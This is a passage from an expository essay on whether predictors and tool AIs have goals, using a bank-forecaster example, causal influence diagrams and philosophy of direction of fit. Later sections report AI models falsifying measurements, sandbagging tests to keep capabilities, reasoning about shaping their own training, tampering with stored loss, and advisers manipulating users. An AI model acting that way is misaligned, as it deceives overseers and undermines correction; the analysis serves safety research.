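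*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. If a forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus a rival's, it gains nothing from making the bank's fate easier for both to predict. Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. One replaces the usual score with an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast was from the true probabilities. The other applies when someone uses the forecast to make a decision, and rewards the forecaster partly for how well things turn out for that person. This can make honest forecasts the best policy, but it does so by giving the forecaster a stake in what happens to the bank.

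## Whether a system that must track the world has goals about the world

A forecaster whose reward depends on how things turn out for its client has a stake in the world. It is less clear whether this is also true of a forecaster that earns points only for being right. An objective is world-directed if it concerns the state of the world and not only the system's output, but that can mean three things:

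- The score depends on a variable in the world.
- The system would score better if it could control that variable.
- The system has both a reason to control the variable and a way to do it, so it has a control incentive on it.

The sealed forecaster's score depends on whether the bank fails, because its forecast is marked against the outcome. The forecaster would gain 0.10 from controlling the outcome, but its forecast can't affect the bank, so it has no control incentive on the outcome. The table compares it with three other forecasters.

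| Forecaster | Score depends on the outcome | Would gain from controlling the outcome | Control incentive on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores 1 for any announcement under ten words | no | no | no |
| sealed, with an audit that is always right | yes | no | no |
| sealed, with a 90% accurate audit | yes | yes | no |
| published | yes | yes, and already does | yes |

(As before, the published forecaster's value of control is zero because it already has all the control it can use.)

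Much of the disagreement about whether predictors have goals comes from mixing up these meanings. Suppose one person says the sealed forecaster's objective is obviously about banks. Another says it would do better if every bank failed, which is worrying. A third says it has no reason to do anything to a bank, because nothing it can do would make a difference. All three are right, and they should all expect the forecaster to follow the audit.

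Their views matter for different decisions. We should ask whether the forecaster has a control incentive if we want to predict what it will do now. Before deciding whether to let it move money or talk to depositors, we should ask what it would gain from controlling the bank, because that gain could become a reason to act once it has the new power.

This doesn't settle the whole disagreement, because all three meanings concern the score. We can also ask whether anything inside the system works like a goal, and philosophers have long debated what distinguishes a goal from a belief.

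### Beliefs that fit the world and desires that the world should fit

In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, not in the list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) traces how later philosophers turned this story into a theory of "direction of fit", in which beliefs, like the detective's record, should fit the world, whereas the world should fit desires. John Searle described the difference as one of responsibility. If a belief is false, the belief is at fault, but if a desire goes unfulfilled, the fault lies, so to speak, with the world.

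Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it to be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about.

A thermostat has a state of each kind. When the room cools to 19°C, the thermometer reading changes to 19, while the setting stays at 20 and the heater comes on. The sealed forecaster's estimate that the bank will fail is like the reading, because it changes with the evidence. The forecaster has nothing like the setting, because no state inside it stays fixed regardless of the facts about the bank and causes the bank to match. When a forecast is wrong, training may change later forecasts, but not the bank. This is the best case for saying that tracking the world isn't a goal. The AI researcher Abram Demski describes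 a similar one-way process, in which learners fit the map to the territory but not the territory to the map.

Direction of fit doesn't always match the direction of influence, however. If the published forecaster announced that a bank would fail and the bank survived, the forecast would be the mistake, like an error in the detective's record. Yet the announcement works like an order, because it makes the bank fail. People's beliefs can do this too, as in Frost's example of someone whose belief that a relationship isn't working helps make it true.

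Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's test is either wrong or circular. The test says that a contrary perception drives out a belief, but an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she doesn't trust that appearance. Limiting the test to perceptions that the person takes to be accurate would make it circular, because taking a perception to be accurate is itself a belief, which is what the test was meant to define.

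They also give two counterexamples to Smith's test. Someone who is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 will keep believing it whatever they seem to see. A fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing. The test seems to get both cases wrong, because the belief persists and the desire doesn't.

The circularity matters less for machines, since we can describe a thermometer without mentioning beliefs. But a machine's estimate can persist despite contrary evidence. A forecaster that began 99.9% sure that a bank was sound would still be 99% sure after a 90% accurate audit found it weak. This doesn't mean the forecaster wants the bank to be sound, because its estimate doesn't lead it to do anything for the bank. Whether a state prompts action therefore seems more important than whether it survives contrary evidence. Frost points out that these are separate properties, so Smith's account doesn't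 rule out a state that changes in response to contrary evidence and also prompts action.

Other philosophers define direction of fit by what ought to happen instead of what tends to happen. Sobel and Copp reply that this gets the explanation backwards, because beliefs ought to track the world only if they are already the kind of state that can. Frost objects that the two directions aren't symmetrical, because any belief can be true or false, but some intentions give us nothing to judge. In an example from Anscombe, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be mistaken. It is also odd to blame the world for not fitting our desires, even if someone who can't get into last year's jeans may say that the jeans ought to fit.

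Frost concludes that Anscombe was really comparing beliefs with actions, which can go wrong in different ways. This reading also supports the view that the sealed forecaster has no goal about the bank. The forecaster only makes announcements, which succeed if they are right, whether or not the bank survives.

Several philosophers have defended or revised the idea of direction of fit. Gregory's *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) proposes that beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world, while desires give us reason to change the world. Frost doubts that every desire gives us reason to change the world. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also favours a normative account. Followers of Hume have used direction of fit to support their theory of motivation, but the paper warns that a normative account may disappoint them because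 Kantians can accept it too.

Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, separates a state's direction of fit from the conditions under which we should revise that state. Assumptions and fantasies represent things as being a certain way, as beliefs do, but we needn't give them up when they are false. Archer classes them with beliefs because of the inferences they allow. From the assumption that a door is shut, we can infer whatever follows from its being shut, which we can't do from a desire to shut it. This distinction helps describe systems that simulate imaginary situations. A forecaster that works out what would happen if a sound bank were weak is neither mistaken about the bank nor trying to weaken it.

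None of these critics denies that beliefs and desires differ. Sobel and Copp expect the difference to lie in the various roles the two play, including in inference, rather than in a single direction of fit. So we can still claim that tracking isn't a goal without using the metaphor, provided we can say what other roles a state must play to count as a goal.

### Signals that describe and direct

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations describe the world and direct action at the same time. A list can do either job, since it can describe what is in a bag or tell someone what to buy. Millikan (2001), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, adds that the most primitive representations do both. A description is useful only to a creature that can combine it with a goal. A simpler creature needs a signal that means both "there is danger" and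 "run".

A prediction can also act as an instruction, depending on who or what receives it, even if the forecaster itself doesn't change. Suppose a forecast of failure goes straight to a program that freezes the bank's accounts, and the freeze makes the bank fail. In the diagram, the program adds an arrow from the forecast to the outcome, which creates the same control incentive as publication.

One objection is that nothing could satisfy both directions of fit. *Against representations with two directions of fit* gives the example of a list that includes bananas and a basket that contains none. If each had to change to match the other, someone would cross bananas off the list and put them in the basket, and the two would still disagree. This is a problem if both directions apply to the same content, but not for a signal that describes one thing and directs another, such as one that means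 both "there is danger here" and "run".

The category may also be too broad. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the claim that simple representations both describe and direct, combined with the theory of representation usually behind it, implies that all representations do. Ward (2026) sets a stricter test for directive representations, which must help to explain how a system reaches the same outcome under varying conditions and can't be tied to one particular behaviour. A thermostat's setting seems to pass, because the same setting turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one. The forecast that triggers the freeze always produces the same response, so it seems to fail. By this standard, a prediction can trigger an action without containing a goal.

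### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference challenges the division between tracking and steering. In this theory, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between a system's predictions and its observations. The system can revise its beliefs to fit the world or act to make the world match its predictions.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out the mathematics. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. In perception, the system chooses the belief with the lowest variational free energy, which is an upper limit on its surprise at what it has just observed. For action, it also has a goal distribution, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. It then chooses a policy with a low expected free energy:

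expected free energy = expected surprise relative to the goal − expected information about the hidden state of the world

A creature whose goal distribution strongly favours a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Its goal works like a prediction that the creature makes true by acting.

The best argument for this view is that it explains tracking and steering in the same terms, and the two often serve the same end. A forecaster that wants to be less surprised by a bank's fate can order an audit or ruin the bank. A well-known objection is that a creature trying only to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. The forecaster that always announces failure avoids surprise in a similar way, because every bank fails as predicted.

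The usual answer is that the goal distribution and the value of information keep the creature out of the dark room. But adding a goal distribution brings back much of the division that the theory was supposed to remove. The system revises its beliefs when they don't match its observations, whereas it keeps its goal distribution and tries to change the observations to match. In Levine's account, perception and action also minimise different quantities, although both quantities are built from surprise.

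Even a system with no preference between outcomes can have a reason to influence them. Suppose a system's goal distribution gives failure and survival equal probability. Using natural logarithms, its expected surprise is 0.69 whatever happens to the banks, so only the information term matters. If the system leaves the banks alone, 30% are weak, and watching which ones fail gives it 0.61 units of information about their condition. If it made every bank fail, it would learn nothing, so it has no reason to do that. It would learn most, 0.69 units, if half the banks were weak, so it would gain from weakening some of the sound banks at random. Rewarding curiosity instead of accuracy changes the system's incentive to influence the banks but doesn't remove it.

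### What competence requires

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby considered a regulator that acts on a system to make some outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. "Model" in their theorem means only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

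The result is much weaker than its title. A regulator that does the same thing in every state counts as a model, because a constant is a function. The theorem also equates good regulation with predictable outcomes, even if those outcomes are terrible. The regulator can respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to work out that state from evidence. The forecaster that always announces failure counts as a good regulator because it makes the outcome perfectly predictable, even though its "model" contains no information about any bank.

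Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a more informative result in 2024. As Levine explains, they consider an agent that makes a decision in a causal influence diagram, where the researcher knows how the agent scores points. The researcher changes the environment in many ways, such as fixing a variable or hiding an observation, and tells the agent about each change. If the agent always does nearly as well as possible, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to the best possible score, and is exact if the agent always achieves it. This holds for almost all diagrams that meet the theorem's conditions, with exceptions such as exact ties.

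The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose we vary the share of weak banks and tell the sealed forecaster the new share each time. After a report of weakness, it announces survival if fewer than 10% of banks are weak and failure if more than 10% are. At exactly 10%, the two announcements must be equally good. We can therefore infer, without looking inside the forecaster, that it treats the audit as 90% accurate. Richens and Everitt repeat this step to recover the rest of the causal model.

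Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables in the environment that affect its score. The sealed forecaster meets this assumption, but the published one doesn't. So the theorem shows that a system can need a detailed causal model to make good predictions, even if it can't influence what it predicts.

Richens, Everitt and Abel proved a companion result in 2025 for agents that do change their environment. It assumes a finite environment with fixed rules and a state the agent can see. If an agent can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone is enough to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Even for agents that usually fail, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sub-goals the agent can chain together, so four times as many sub-goals halve it.

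In these results, the need for a world model comes from steering well under many different conditions, so a system can steer without having one. The sprinkler on a timer has none. Levine's example is a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, it turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. An agent that kept the room warm despite such changes would have to keep track of which device did what.

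A system can need to track the world without having goals about it. The sealed forecaster may need an excellent model of banks, but it has no control incentive on them. Capable predictors and capable agents both need world models, so if we find one in a system, we can conclude that the system has some of the knowledge it would need to pursue a goal, but not that it has a goal.

Behaviour doesn't easily settle the question either. As Levine notes, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals, which is why Richens and Everitt have to assume that the researcher knows how the system is scored. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that we can describe any system as pursuing some goal, given suitable beliefs. If the system doesn't act at random, we can even find a goal and beliefs for which its actual behaviour is the only optimal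 behaviour. To do this, we suppose it believes that acting in any other way would make success impossible.

A forecaster that follows the audit could be trying to be right about banks or to agree with the auditor. We could test this by telling it that the auditor has begun to report the opposite of the truth. A forecaster whose goal was accuracy would start contradicting the audit. But whatever it did, we could invent another goal that fitted the new behaviour as well. McGregor and colleagues accept that such invented goals are rarely useful explanations, and their framework doesn't yet include a way to judge which explanations are better. So to conclude that a system has a goal, we need evidence that it behaves as if it had one and a reason to prefer that explanation to one without a goal.

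### Plasticity and empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures influence in both directions between an agent's observations and its actions, without assuming any goal. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment is how much its actions can influence its later observations. Both measures use directed information, which adds up over time how much one sequence helps predict the next step of another, beyond what the second sequence's own past already predicts.

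The agent's actions are the environment's inputs, and the agent's observations are the environment's outputs, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob is the same as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same period, because their sum has an upper limit that depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has the most to learn from watching. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely, so it learns nothing new from watching. An agent can still alternate between learning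 and controlling, as the thermostat does.

Unlike incentives, these quantities don't depend on a score. A sealed forecaster that follows the 90% accurate audit has a plasticity of about 0.92 bits per bank. If the audit were a coin toss and the forecaster still followed it, its plasticity would rise to 1 bit, because the reports would be less predictable. But the forecaster would have no response incentive, since the reports would be worthless.

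Empowerment differs from a control incentive in a similar way. Suppose the published forecaster has no audit but learns what happens to each bank. By varying its announcements, it could influence what it later observes by up to about 0.50 bits per bank. Its control incentive favours always announcing failure, which uses none of this capacity because announcements that never vary carry no information. If the forecaster never learned what happened to the banks, it would have no empowerment over their fate, however many it caused to fail.

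Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. This criterion includes the thermostat and excludes the sealed forecaster, whose forecasts don't affect anything it later observes. But it would count a published forecaster that followed the audit and saw the outcomes as an agent, even if training had never favoured any forecast for its effect on a bank. A forecaster that always announced failure would make every bank fail, but it would not be an agent because it ignores everything it observes.

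## Why a trained system may not match its diagram

Whether the published forecaster counts as an agent depends on the definition, and whether it has a control incentive on the bank can depend on how we draw it. Suppose the forecaster works from a table of past results. For each kind of audit report, the table shows how often each announcement has come true, and the forecaster makes the announcement with the higher figure. Once it has tried both announcements often enough, the table looks like this:

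| Audit report | "Failure" came true | "Survival" came true |
|---|---|---|
| weakness | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| clean | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The forecaster therefore always announces failure. If we draw it as a single system that maximises its accuracy, it has a control incentive on the outcome, as before. But we could also draw the decision-maker as only the part that reads the table. Its score is then the figure it picks, which depends only on the report and the announcement. The outcome no longer affects the score, so the decision-maker has no control incentive on the outcome, even though the same banks fail.

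The general version of this example appears in Carey's thesis, where Carey credits it to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If a diagram shows the whole system as one agent that maximises reward, the agent has a control incentive on the next state, because that state affects the reward. That incentive disappears if the agent in the diagram is only the part that maximises the estimate, and the agent's effect on the next state then looks like a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to getting reward in the second case, since the tuning happened when the system learned the estimates.

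Carey also defines an impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy changes a variable by more than a chosen amount from its value under a baseline policy. A diagram allows one whenever the decision can affect both the variable and the score, even by separate routes. This test gives the same result for both drawings of the Q-learner. There is also an impact on the banks in both drawings of the forecaster, because 70 more banks in 100 fail than if the forecaster always announced survival. However, the test can't distinguish effects that helped shape the estimates from accidental ones.

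Actor-critic systems raise the same problem. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's score depends on how closely its estimate matches the actual reward. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a plausible diagram, also raised by Christiano, that marks only the critic as a decision-maker. In that diagram, neither the next state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its score, so the test wrongly finds no control incentive on either, even though the system learns to reach rewarding states.

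Kenton and colleagues say that the correct diagram has two agents, the actor and the critic, but the control incentive test covers only one. A test for two agents would have to capture their combined influence. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic restores the expected control incentives on the state and the reward.

### Finding the decision-maker by experiment

To avoid such mistakes, Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test of what counts as a decision. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

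The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right on a patch of ice. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse has a 70% chance of getting the cheese if it goes right and a 30% chance if it goes left. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left.

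The method pairs each variable with a mechanism variable, which sets the rule for how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping. An experimenter changes one rule at a time, lets the system learn about the change, and records which other rules change.

Two further checks identify the decisions and the utilities. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was. So it adapts because of the effects of its choice, which makes the choice a decision. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice. Its position is therefore only a means to getting the cheese, which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents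 respond optimally to every change.

To apply the test to the forecaster with the table, suppose the government guarantees all deposits, so that announcements no longer cause runs. The part that reads the table still picks the higher figure, but the figures change as new results arrive. After a clean report, an announcement of failure now comes true about 5% of the time instead of always, so the forecaster goes back to following the audit. The forecaster and its table together have adapted to a change in the effect of its announcements.

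Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the path tests only if the rule for every non-decision variable stays the same when other rules change. The second drawing of the forecaster breaks this condition because it treats the table as a fixed scoring rule, even though the figures depend on how depositors react.

They make the same objection to scoring a content recommender by predicted clicks. If designers train the click predictor on ordinary records of past users, its predictions will reflect how posts change people's opinions. The recommender will then adapt to how users can be influenced, although the diagram shows no control incentive on their opinions. Training the predictor on posts offered individually is meant to prevent this, but the diagram is the same for both predictors.

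Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether we include the process that created it. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues count the training process of most reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but not the policy it produces, because the policy stops adapting when training ends. A language model might count as an agent without retraining if it could read about the deposit guarantee and change its forecasts, as a person would.

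However, adaptation doesn't show that a policy was chosen for its effects. The forecaster that started with records from a financial crisis adapts to its own influence, even though its developers only refit it to the latest data and its training never compares the effects of different announcements. It announces failure every time as long as its announcements cause runs, and it would go back to relying on the audit if they stopped causing them.

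The method also leaves several modelling choices open. If we leave the true utility out of the model, the method labels the variables that feed into it as utilities. If two agents share a utility, as when a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, the method merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent that affects its own utility only through another agent's choices.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The 2024 paper avoids this problem by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal models. Carey agrees that the choice of mechanisms still matters and says researchers need to better understand how it affects the results.

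### Learning in one direction

A diagram also shows the score as the end of a path, but in a computer the score is a number in memory, which a system could in principle change. Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) and the discussion that followed consider whether training could teach a predictor to change that number, or to change the world so that its predictions come true.

Demski argues that learning to predict normally adjusts beliefs to fit reality, not the reverse. Suppose a neural network could give a slightly worse answer to one question to make a later question much easier. Supervised learning, which trains a network on questions with known answers, adjusts it one answer at a time, so it penalises the parts that gave the worse answer. It then rewards whichever parts answer the easier question well, including those that did nothing to make it easier. Demski compares these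 parts to parasites because they benefit from the manipulation without being penalised for it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward the manipulation itself because it tracks how actions affect later rewards.

He makes the same argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis. It combines their predictions, giving more weight to simpler hypotheses and to those that have predicted the data well. A hypothesis can manipulate the world only while it has enough weight to affect the combined prediction.

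Suppose that exaggerating the danger to one bank makes a second bank's fate easy to predict. Each month, a manipulative hypothesis gives the first bank's actual outcome a probability of 0.4, while a free-riding hypothesis gives it 0.5. Both then predict the second bank perfectly. The manipulative hypothesis's weight relative to the free-riding one therefore falls by a fifth each month. If they start with equal weights, its weight is about a tenth of the other's after ten months. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little influence to continue manipulating.

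This argument applies when manipulation lowers accuracy on one question but brings a gain on another. It doesn't apply to the bank's self-fulfilling forecast, because announcing that the bank will fail makes it fail, so the forecast loses no accuracy. The training method also matters. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selection between copies often produced models that made their next task easier, but gradient descent alone didn't.

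Demski says his argument doesn't rule out inner optimisers, which are learned systems that pursue their own goals. If one coherent part of a network controls all its answers, that part may get the credit for a successful manipulation, and few other parts may be able to share the credit without contributing. He claims only that training can favour one-directional learning as long as the system doesn't change the rules of the game.

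### The score as a physical variable

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that a predictor could manipulate its current score without influencing future questions. Training might produce a model whose goal is a low value in the memory location that stores its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. At first, the model would pursue this goal by answering questions accurately. Once capable enough, it might find an output that exploits a flaw in the software or hardware that processes its answers, and use that output to overwrite the loss or the stored correct answer.

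Sealing the bank forecast wouldn't prevent this, because the scoring program still has to read it. A forecaster that can submit only "failure" or "survival" has little chance of exploiting a flaw in that program. If it could submit any text, it might find a message that made the program record a perfect score every time, raising its average from 0.90 to 1.00. The diagram would then need another arrow, from the forecast to the stored score. The forecast still couldn't affect the bank, but the score would no longer measure accuracy.

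The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger answered that he would be very surprised if a learned goal took this form. He expects training to produce goals that are simple and easy to define in terms of a model's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals the goal of avoiding pain, which they can feel, rather than the goal of spreading their DNA, which they would need a complex model of the world to represent. A goal about a particular memory location is more like the goal of spreading DNA. Hubinger made an exception for models that behave well during training to pursue a different goal later, since they might tamper with the score as a means to that goal.

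Wei Dai wasn't convinced. He argued that if the training questions were diverse enough, a model with a simpler goal would score worse than one whose goal was to minimise the stored loss, so enough further training might produce the second model. But he agreed that a deceptive model might appear first. Another participant suggested that a model's goal could also change during training. A model that began by aiming for accurate answers might learn that these always matched a value stored in memory and come to aim to match that value instead. If people had entered some of the stored answers wrongly, training would favour this change, because matching the stored answers would score better than answering correctly.

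The disagreement is about which goals training would reach first, and the exchange relies on argument rather than experiments. The agents that METR studied in 2026 broke into another company's systems mainly to find out how their test was scored, which shows that AI agents can treat scoring as something in the world to investigate. But investigating how a test is scored doesn't show that an agent cares about a stored number or would overwrite it.

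### Goals that training didn't specify

Even if nothing interferes with the score, a trained system may consider effects that the score doesn't reward. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe a language model that reasons about how its actions might affect later models. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and found this reasoning while reading transcripts of standard tests. The model sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a harmful action and make similar actions more likely in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

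They call this update-aware reasoning and say it happens "occasionally". They hadn't tried to produce it, and it appeared in tests that didn't mention training or future models. In their examples, the model seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep training from changing those goals.

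A diagram of a single training task wouldn't include this influence, because the task's score doesn't depend on what later models do. To represent it, we would need to add a path from the model's action to the training update and then to later behaviour. Even then, later behaviour would pass the path tests for a control incentive only if we also changed the utility to include something the model cared about beyond the task.

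Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning out of elaborate reasoning about tests and attempts to get reward. OpenAI has described similar "metagaming", in which a model reasons about whether it is in a test or training environment and what that environment might be. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also be wrong about what is rewarded. For example, it might recognise a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that it will be rewarded for following them.

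A system's goals can also come from its instructions. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025), GPT-5 sometimes falsified measurements it gave to auditors, broke explicit promises, or deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing capabilities that would help it reach a long-term goal. It was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The rate of deception depended heavily on how strongly the instructions stated a goal. On one test, a stronger statement raised it from 3.4% to 21%.

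The model's training was the same in both conditions, so we couldn't have predicted the difference from a diagram of the training objective. These results measure deception, which is only indirect evidence of how consistently a model pursues a goal. But they suggest that for a system that takes instructions, we need to analyse the goal it is given as well as the one used in training.

### What the path tests can still rule out

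We can show that a forecaster has no control incentive on a bank by establishing either that the forecast can't affect the bank, for example because nobody reads it, or that the bank can't affect the forecaster's score. The first argument is much more robust. If nothing the forecaster does can affect the bank, it can't steer the bank, whatever goal it has learned and whichever part of it we mark as the decision-maker.

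For this to hold, the causal links missing from the diagram must also be missing from the world. We have to check every output, including anything the system can do before it makes its forecast, and every route by which an output could have an effect. The scoring program is one route. Training is another, if developers use today's sealed forecasts to train a later forecaster whose announcements depositors will read.

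Path-specific objectives and predicted clicks both change the score so that it no longer depends on the bank, which gives a weaker guarantee. If the scoring rule itself doesn't adapt to the system's influence, steering the delicate variable earns no reward, but the system may have learned to pursue something other than reward. *Partial Agency* similarly argues that a selection process that is indifferent to some effect needn't produce agents that are indifferent to it.

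The same distinction applies to response incentives. If race has no directed path to any of a grade predictor's inputs, its predictions can't respond to race, however badly it was trained. If gender is an input but is useless for predicting grades, the test shows only that an optimal predictor can ignore it, and a badly trained one may still predict different grades for men and women.

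## What the distinction shows about tool AI

The hope behind tool AI is that a system can have all the response incentives its job requires, but no control incentives except on its own output and its score. The sealed forecaster meets this standard and the published forecaster doesn't, although both have the same audit and scoring rule. We therefore can't tell whether a system meets the standard from its program alone. We also need to know who reads its output and what they do with it.

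### Showing a plan and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. It was part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and explains the result. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, so they could build very capable AI as a tool. Since the tool would have no instruction to maximise anything in the world, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

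Some people objected that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that the tool could take its data as fixed and tell the user what else would be worth collecting. The bank forecaster would then recommend a second audit instead of ordering one. This is slower, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes that delay in its case for agents.

Karnofsky's proposal addresses control incentives. It keeps the calculation, which has to respond to the data, and removes the step where the system acts. But an explanation is also an output, and the person who reads it may act on it. A commenter on the same post noticed that the tool's prediction step is ambiguous. It could mean predicting what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the program recommended it.

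Suppose an adviser has two plans for rescuing a bank. Plan A would save $10 million, but the regulator would accept it only half the time. Plan B would save $7 million, and the regulator would accept it 90% of the time. If the adviser ranks the plans by what it predicts each would save if the regulator carried it out, it chooses A. If it ranks them by what it predicts would happen if it recommended each one, it chooses B, because the expected savings are $6.3 million for B and $5 million for A. An adviser that chooses in this second way also gains from any wording that makes acceptance more likely, whether or not the wording is accurate, so it has a control incentive on the regulator's decision.

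Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that the phrase "explain the result to the user" leaves out much of the difficulty. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so something has to select which parts to show. Formally, a tool that did this well would model the user, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Such a tool would have a control incentive on the user's beliefs.

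He also described how different goals for the explanation could go wrong. A system that aimed for a good outcome might tell the user something false that led them to bring it about. One that aimed to make the user happy might persuade them to take drugs. Aiming for accuracy could also cause harm. In an example from another commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

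Yudkowsky's argument applies to tools that choose explanations based on their predicted effect. Google Maps uses a display that its designers fixed in advance, so it has no control incentive on what the driver believes. A fixed display works well for routes but would be much less helpful for explaining a new drug or an economic policy.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed getting the benefits of very capable AI from many services with bounded tasks instead of a single agent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with realising before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as such services. One of Drexler's arguments is about response incentives. A translation system gets better if it knows some chemistry, history and mathematics, but this knowledge doesn't widen its task. Its translations should depend on a great many facts about the world, and it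 has no reason to change any of them. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this, and warns that the same knowledge would be very dangerous in an autonomous, profit-maximising corporation.

Drexler also addresses control incentives. An adviser trying to produce results has a reason to distort costs and risks so that its client will accept the advice. Drexler suggests optimising the advice for the results it would produce if the client accepted it. The adviser then gains nothing from persuasion, because the value of an adopted plan doesn't depend on how likely the client was to adopt it. By this standard, the adviser to the regulator should recommend plan A.

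The condition has to concern what would happen if clients followed the advice, rather than what happened to those who did. Suppose a loan saves 90% of banks that are only short of cash and 30% of banks that are insolvent, and an adviser has equal numbers of each as clients. If they all took the loan, it would save 60% of them. The adviser could raise its success rate among the banks that accept to 90% by wording its advice to put off the insolvent ones, even if the loan was their best hope. Scoring the adviser on its record would therefore reward it for influencing who accepts.

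Drexler also argues that strong optimisation keeps a service focused on its task, because effort spent on anything else lowers its performance. This discourages side effects that don't improve the score, but not persuasion that raises it. He accepts that competition may favour the most appealing advice over the best, much as it favours news stories that attract attention over true ones.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

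The Scientist AI Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, is the most detailed current design for a tool of this kind. It takes a question and some context and returns a probability. The paper lists requirements for such a system and proves what would follow if a system met them, but nobody has yet shown how to meet them all.

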